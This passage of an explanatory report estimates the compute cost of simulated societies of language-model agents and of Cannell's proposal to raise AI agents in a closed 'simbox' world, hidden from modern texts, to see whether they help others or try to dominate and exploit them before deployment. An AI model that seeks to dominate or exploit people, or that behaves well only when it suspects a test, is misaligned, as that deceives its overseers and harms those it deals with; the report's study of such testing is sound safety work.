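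It costs even more to give every agent its own weights, so that each one can grow into a different individual. A provider can afford to sell tokens at $20 per million because many users share each reading of the weights from memory. In the third section's example, a network with a terabyte of active weights filled at least 13 H100s. An agent that shares its weights with nobody needs all 13 to itself, at about $31 an hour on a one-year contract, and 1,000 of them would cost $5.4 billion over 20 years. (Agents that differ only in a small set of added weights, like the two that DWELL adds to its model, would cost much less.)

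### Towns and cities of language models

Researchers have already run societies of language-model agents for far less per inhabitant, mostly because the inhabitants think less often.

The best-known early example is Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants that Park and colleagues published in 2023. Each inhabitant keeps a growing record of its experiences, and a language model uses the relevant parts to plan its day, choose where to go and decide what to say. *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost at about $25 per agent for each hour of real time, assuming that two simulated days cost $2,000 for the whole town, or $80 per inhabitant.

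That may be too high. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) reports that a town of 25 agents used 25.4 million tokens. Most were input tokens, so the total would be somewhat more than $127 at today's input price of $5 per million. If the $2,000 run had used the same number of tokens, it would have cost $79 per million, more than twice the highest price in the table above. The two runs may have differed in length or in the number of calls.

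Both teams cut the cost by calling the language model less often. In Kaiya and colleagues' system, the model chooses a general activity, such as talking to someone, and the agent continues until a simple rule stops it, for example when a timer runs out or the conversation starts repeating. The team estimates that this and similar changes made its agents 30 to 100 times cheaper than Park's, at $0.25 to $0.83 an hour. When the team made the model choose again at every step, the agents did no better at solving a murder mystery.

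*Affordable Generative Agents* cut the number of tokens to 31% of the original in a town of three, but only to 43% in a town of 25. The method left reactions to other inhabitants unchanged, and people in a bigger town meet more often. Savings on routine behaviour therefore reduce the total by a smaller share in a crowded world.

*Project Sid* (2024) put language-model agents into Minecraft, where they have to respond in real time. Each agent runs ten modules at once, for tasks such as speaking, planning and remembering, and uses small networks that aren't language models for quick reflexes. In one test, 50 agents lived together for more than four hours, or 12 Minecraft days. Larger tests had 500 to 1,000 agents in several towns. Altera, the company that ran the tests, doesn't report their cost. At $3.60 an hour each, 1,000 agents would cost $3,600 an hour, not counting input.

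The most detailed timings come from AgentSociety, which simulates city life with roads, jobs, shops and a bank. In *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran it on 24 A800 GPUs with a small language model of 7 billion weights. In each round, every agent gets a turn to decide what to do, and then the city's clock moves forward five minutes, however long the model took to answer.

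| Agents | Real seconds per round (fastest set-up) | Speed per agent (× real time) | Total speed (× real time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 23 | 23,000 |
| 3,000 | 29.0 | 10 | 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 81.5 | 3.7 | 37,000 |
| 30,000 | 252 | 1.2 | 36,000 |

As in the robot simulators, adding copies raises the total speed until the chips are full, and after that, adding more makes each agent wait longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the speed depended mainly on calls to the language model, which took two minutes on average with 30,000 agents. When they divided the 30,000 agents among more processes, too many calls failed for the run to work.

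At these speeds, a simulation of 1,000 agents could cover 20 years in about ten and a half months. Even at the H100 price of $2.35 an hour each, the A800 chips would cost about $435,000, compared with $630 million for the agents at the start of this section. But each agent makes only about one call every five minutes and writes 62 tokens, or some 45 words, per call. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would write 15,000 tokens in five minutes.

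Larger societies use even less compute per agent. OASIS supports up to a million agents, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but many are inactive at any moment and some of their actions don't involve a language model. The system in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) replaces many of the language model's answers with those of smaller networks trained to imitate it. Such a population can show how a rumour spreads, but it doesn't run a separate large model for each agent.

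Published costs also need checking. *SimCity* (2025), which simulates a city's economy, reports a cost of about $0.25 per step but a total of $180 for a 180-step run, which would be $1 per step.

Agents that do work need far more tokens than agents that walk around a simulated city. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, their output would be worth $108,000 an hour, or about $950 million a year, at a list price of $20 per million tokens. Anthropic doesn't pay the list price, though, only the cost of its own computing.

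The agents in these simulated societies act and remember, but nobody trains them during the run, and running them for longer doesn't necessarily make them more capable. In *Project Sid*, 49 agents spent four hours exploring separately and collecting as many different items as they could. Together they found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items, and the count levelled off at about the same point in repeated runs. An agent raised in a closed simulation would have to keep improving for years.

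### Twenty years in a closed world

Cannell, whose estimates for brain-sized networks appear in the third section, proposes in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that developers test agents' character by raising them in a simulation. The agents would grow up among other intelligent agents in a historical or fantasy world. Developers would watch whether they help others or try to dominate them, then change the design and raise new ones. The world would have magic instead of computers, and no modern texts, so that its inhabitants would have little reason to suspect a test. Only a design that had behaved well would be trained on knowledge of our world.

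Cannell argues that training in closed worlds would cost very little extra. If developers need N full training runs to find a good design, they can do all of them in closed worlds and then do one last run with access to modern knowledge, for a total of N + 1 runs instead of N.

He estimated the size of that run by multiplying 10^16 operations a second, which he thought was enough for a brain-sized model, by 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years of experience. The result is 10^25 operations, which he estimated would take 300 GPU-years and cost less than $10 million. This estimate assumes that each GPU performs about 10^15 operations a second, the full peak of an H100. At 40% of that peak, the run would take about 800 H100-years and cost $16 million to $31 million at 2026 prices.

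In his replies to comments, Cannell expected an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which parallel copies could gather about 100 times faster. Because the copies would share one network, 100 of them running at ordinary speed could gather it in 73 days.

### A child or a civilisation?

One commenter objected that the estimate leaves out the data, which would take the most resources to produce. Present models train quickly because people have already written the trillions of words they learn from. A closed simulation can't use modern text, because that text describes AI, computers and the people running the test. The developers would therefore have to recreate the process that produced the text by having many agents live in the simulated world, which is closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent. The commenter thought this would take at least simulated years if the agents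 learned as efficiently as people, and far longer with current methods.

The commenter suggested saving money by running a single large simulation, recording it, and using the recording to train many designs. But testing a design properly would require several such recordings, with a variety of worlds and starting conditions.

Cannell replied that there is no dataset to recreate. A child spends its first years learning to see, move and talk, and only later reads. Children 1,000 years ago learned those skills with much the same brain and no internet. He argued that an agent raised in a simulated past would therefore need no more training than one raised in a simulated present. He would also allow some human writing. The simulated world could have its own books and history, as long as they contained nothing that didn't belong there.

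He asked the commenter to set aside language models and think of agents that learn by acting in increasingly rich games, as DeepMind's had done. His example was VPT, which he said reached expert level in Minecraft with about ten years of human play, far less than the totals in the sixth section. VPT is a poor example for his case because it learned by imitating thousands of people who already knew the game, and a closed simulation would have no such people to record.

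Another commenter made the same point about language, arguing that training on human text gives a model knowledge that took evolution and thousands of years of culture to build up. A simulated agent would first have to learn a language from scratch, and nobody had shown how to make one do that. Cannell thought the obvious method, though untried, was to put a capable enough learner among adults who talk to it and to each other. He guessed that this would take at least ten years of recorded interaction, perhaps from 1,000 volunteers who each gave a couple of weeks.

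Cannell and his critics base their estimates on different learners. Cannell assumes one that learns about as efficiently as a child. His critics doubt that anyone will have such a learner, or that it could get far without the knowledge in human text.

### Three prices for the same idea

In the table, every agent uses 10^16 operations a second, Cannell's figure, and 10^21 operations cost $1,600 to $3,100, the range for H100s in the first section. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, one of the largest published estimates for any training run.

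| Case | Total experience | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 | Cost | Time at ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One upbringing shared by 100 copies | 20 years | 6.3 × 10^24 | an eightieth | $10–20 million | 73 days |
| One upbringing that takes as much experience as OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 1.4 × 10^28 | 28 times | $23–44 billion | 450 years with 100 copies, 73 days with 225,000 |
| A society of 1,000 agents, each living 20 years | 20,000 years | 6.3 × 10^27 | 13 times | $10–20 billion | 20 years |

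At 40% utilisation, each agent uses 25 H100s. The shared upbringing needs 2,500 H100s, and the society needs 25,000 for 20 years. Matching OpenAI Five's amount of experience in 73 days would take 5.6 million H100s.

These agents do far more arithmetic than today's language models. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 FLOP a second. If models of that size were enough, every figure in the FLOP column would fall a thousandfold. The ratios between the three cases would stay the same, so the dispute doesn't depend on how much computation each agent needs.

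Simulating the world would add little to any of these totals, as with the single lifetime in the eighth section, so Cannell is right that the minds take much more compute than the world around them.

### How many years of practice?

OpenAI Five trained for 45,000 simulated years, 2,250 times Cannell's 20 years, and the cost rises in proportion. No agent that started with random weights has come close to learning in 20 years everything a person knows. Even the cheaper second run of OpenAI Five took thousands of simulated years to learn one game, and a child learns many skills.

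Better methods could close much of the gap. A 500-fold saving in experience, like EfficientZero's on Atari games, would reduce 45,000 years to 90, and the cost to between $45 million and $88 million. Nobody has shown a similar saving for anything as broad as a childhood, and methods that need less experience usually do more computation per hour of it, which would raise the 10^16 figure.

Cannell's budget therefore depends on someone reverse-engineering the brain's learning rule, as he expects. A small company could then afford a closed upbringing. If developers have only today's methods for training from random weights, a single upbringing would cost more than any model has so far, and they could not afford N + 1 of them.

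The N + 1 argument also assumes that developers would make the first N runs without modern text anyway. This was more plausible in 2022, when many of the best-known agents learned games from scratch. Today's developers start with a pretrained model, so training without modern text would mean giving up trillions of words of free data and paying to simulate experience instead.

### One mind in many bodies

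When copies of a model share what they learn, a single upbringing takes less time but the same amount of computation. In a society, sharing can reduce both. If 1,000 inhabitants shared one network and needed 20 years of experience in total, they could finish in about a week, for $10–20 million. The society in the table costs a thousand times as much because each inhabitant lives its own 20 years. That is worth paying for only if the developers want separate individuals, or if the society has to produce something that a week of pooled experience can't.

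In *Blog post review*, Peter McCluskey thought that Cannell's proposal might require many individual agents. Cannell hopes to give agents something like the inborn tendencies that lead children to care about others. Evolution may have spent hundreds of millions of years finding those tendencies, so McCluskey expected developers to need a great many trials to find a set that works. Cannell's reply to such worries is that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs can run 100 to 1,000 agents at real time or faster, but only if they share most of their memory. If each agent needs 10^16 operations a second, 1,000 H100s at peak speed could run at most 100 agents, so running 1,000 would require agents that need only a tenth as much compute.

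McCluskey accepted that some arrangement like this might work, but saw a conflict between sharing so much and testing many different sets of instincts. Copies of one network can have different memories and live in different places, but a design with different instincts probably needs its own network. Based on the first row of the table, trying 100 designs would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Developers could test most of them on smaller networks or with shorter childhoods, but might miss behaviour that appears only in capable adults.

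### A village or a culture?

How many neighbours an agent needs depends on what developers want to find out. McCluskey thought a small village would often be enough to show whether the agent exploits people. Developers would need a larger population to see how it treats strangers and rival groups, but he couldn't say how large.

A village of 150 agents, each with 10^16 operations a second, would cost $1.5 billion to $2.9 billion over 20 years. Much of that money would go on villagers the learner isn't watching. Cannell proposes simulating distant places only roughly, as video games already do. If the villagers were ordinary language models at $3.60 an hour each, and an average of three were active near the learner, they would cost $1.9 million over the 20 years. Simulated people were also a small part of the cost in *PersonaCUABench*, where the simulated users and automatic judges cost about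 $22 for each model tested, compared with almost $600 for the agents themselves.

Ordinary language models learned from modern text, so a villager run by one could mention a computer and reveal the test. Villagers who know nothing of the modern world would first have to learn to be villagers. One reader of McCluskey's review argued that the computing for a community is a minor problem compared with getting humanlike minds to put in it at all. Cannell replied to McCluskey that training one network in many bodies automatically supplies a population, since the copies can live together. This provides enough villagers, but they all start as infants.

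McCluskey saw promise in the approach but concluded that "the default outcome seems to be failure", because the cost of computing would make it uncompetitive or lead developers to cut the testing short. His conclusion depends on how many upbringings and neighbours a convincing test requires, since a single upbringing would cost little if Cannell is right about learning. Neither he nor Cannell gives a number.

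If the agents have to create a culture, the cost has no obvious upper limit. The society of 1,000 would cost more than OpenAI Five's 45,000 years if it had to run for more than 45 years, which is less than two human generations. Running it for 1,000 years would take 3.2 × 10^29 FLOP and cost $500 billion to $1 trillion. At ordinary speed, it would also take 1,000 years of real time. A literal replay of human history would take about 10^36 FLOP, assuming 30 years of life for each of the roughly 117 billion people who, by a common estimate, have been born so far.

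Producing enough text to train a large model would be easier than producing text worth training on. A thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second for 20 years would produce about 32 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. Human text is valuable because of what people had found out before they wrote it. Agents whose knowledge levelled off after a few hours would fill their 32 trillion tokens with repetition.

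Developers could avoid most of this cost by giving the agents an existing culture instead of waiting for them to develop one. Cannell's rule allows old books, and the surviving Greek literature from Homer to the fall of Byzantium contains somewhat more than 100 million words. That is about as many as a 13-year-old has heard, so it is plenty for a learner as efficient as a child. Qwen3's training data was about 250,000 times larger.

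Human teachers would be affordable too, at least for an efficient learner. If Cannell's 1,000 volunteers each taught for 80 hours at $20 an hour, his ten years of conversation would cost $1.6 million. They would have to stay in character and couldn't talk faster than usual, but 1,000 of them could teach 1,000 copies at once. A learner that needed 45,000 years of experience, as OpenAI Five did, would need 4,500 times as many hours of teaching, or about $7 billion in wages.
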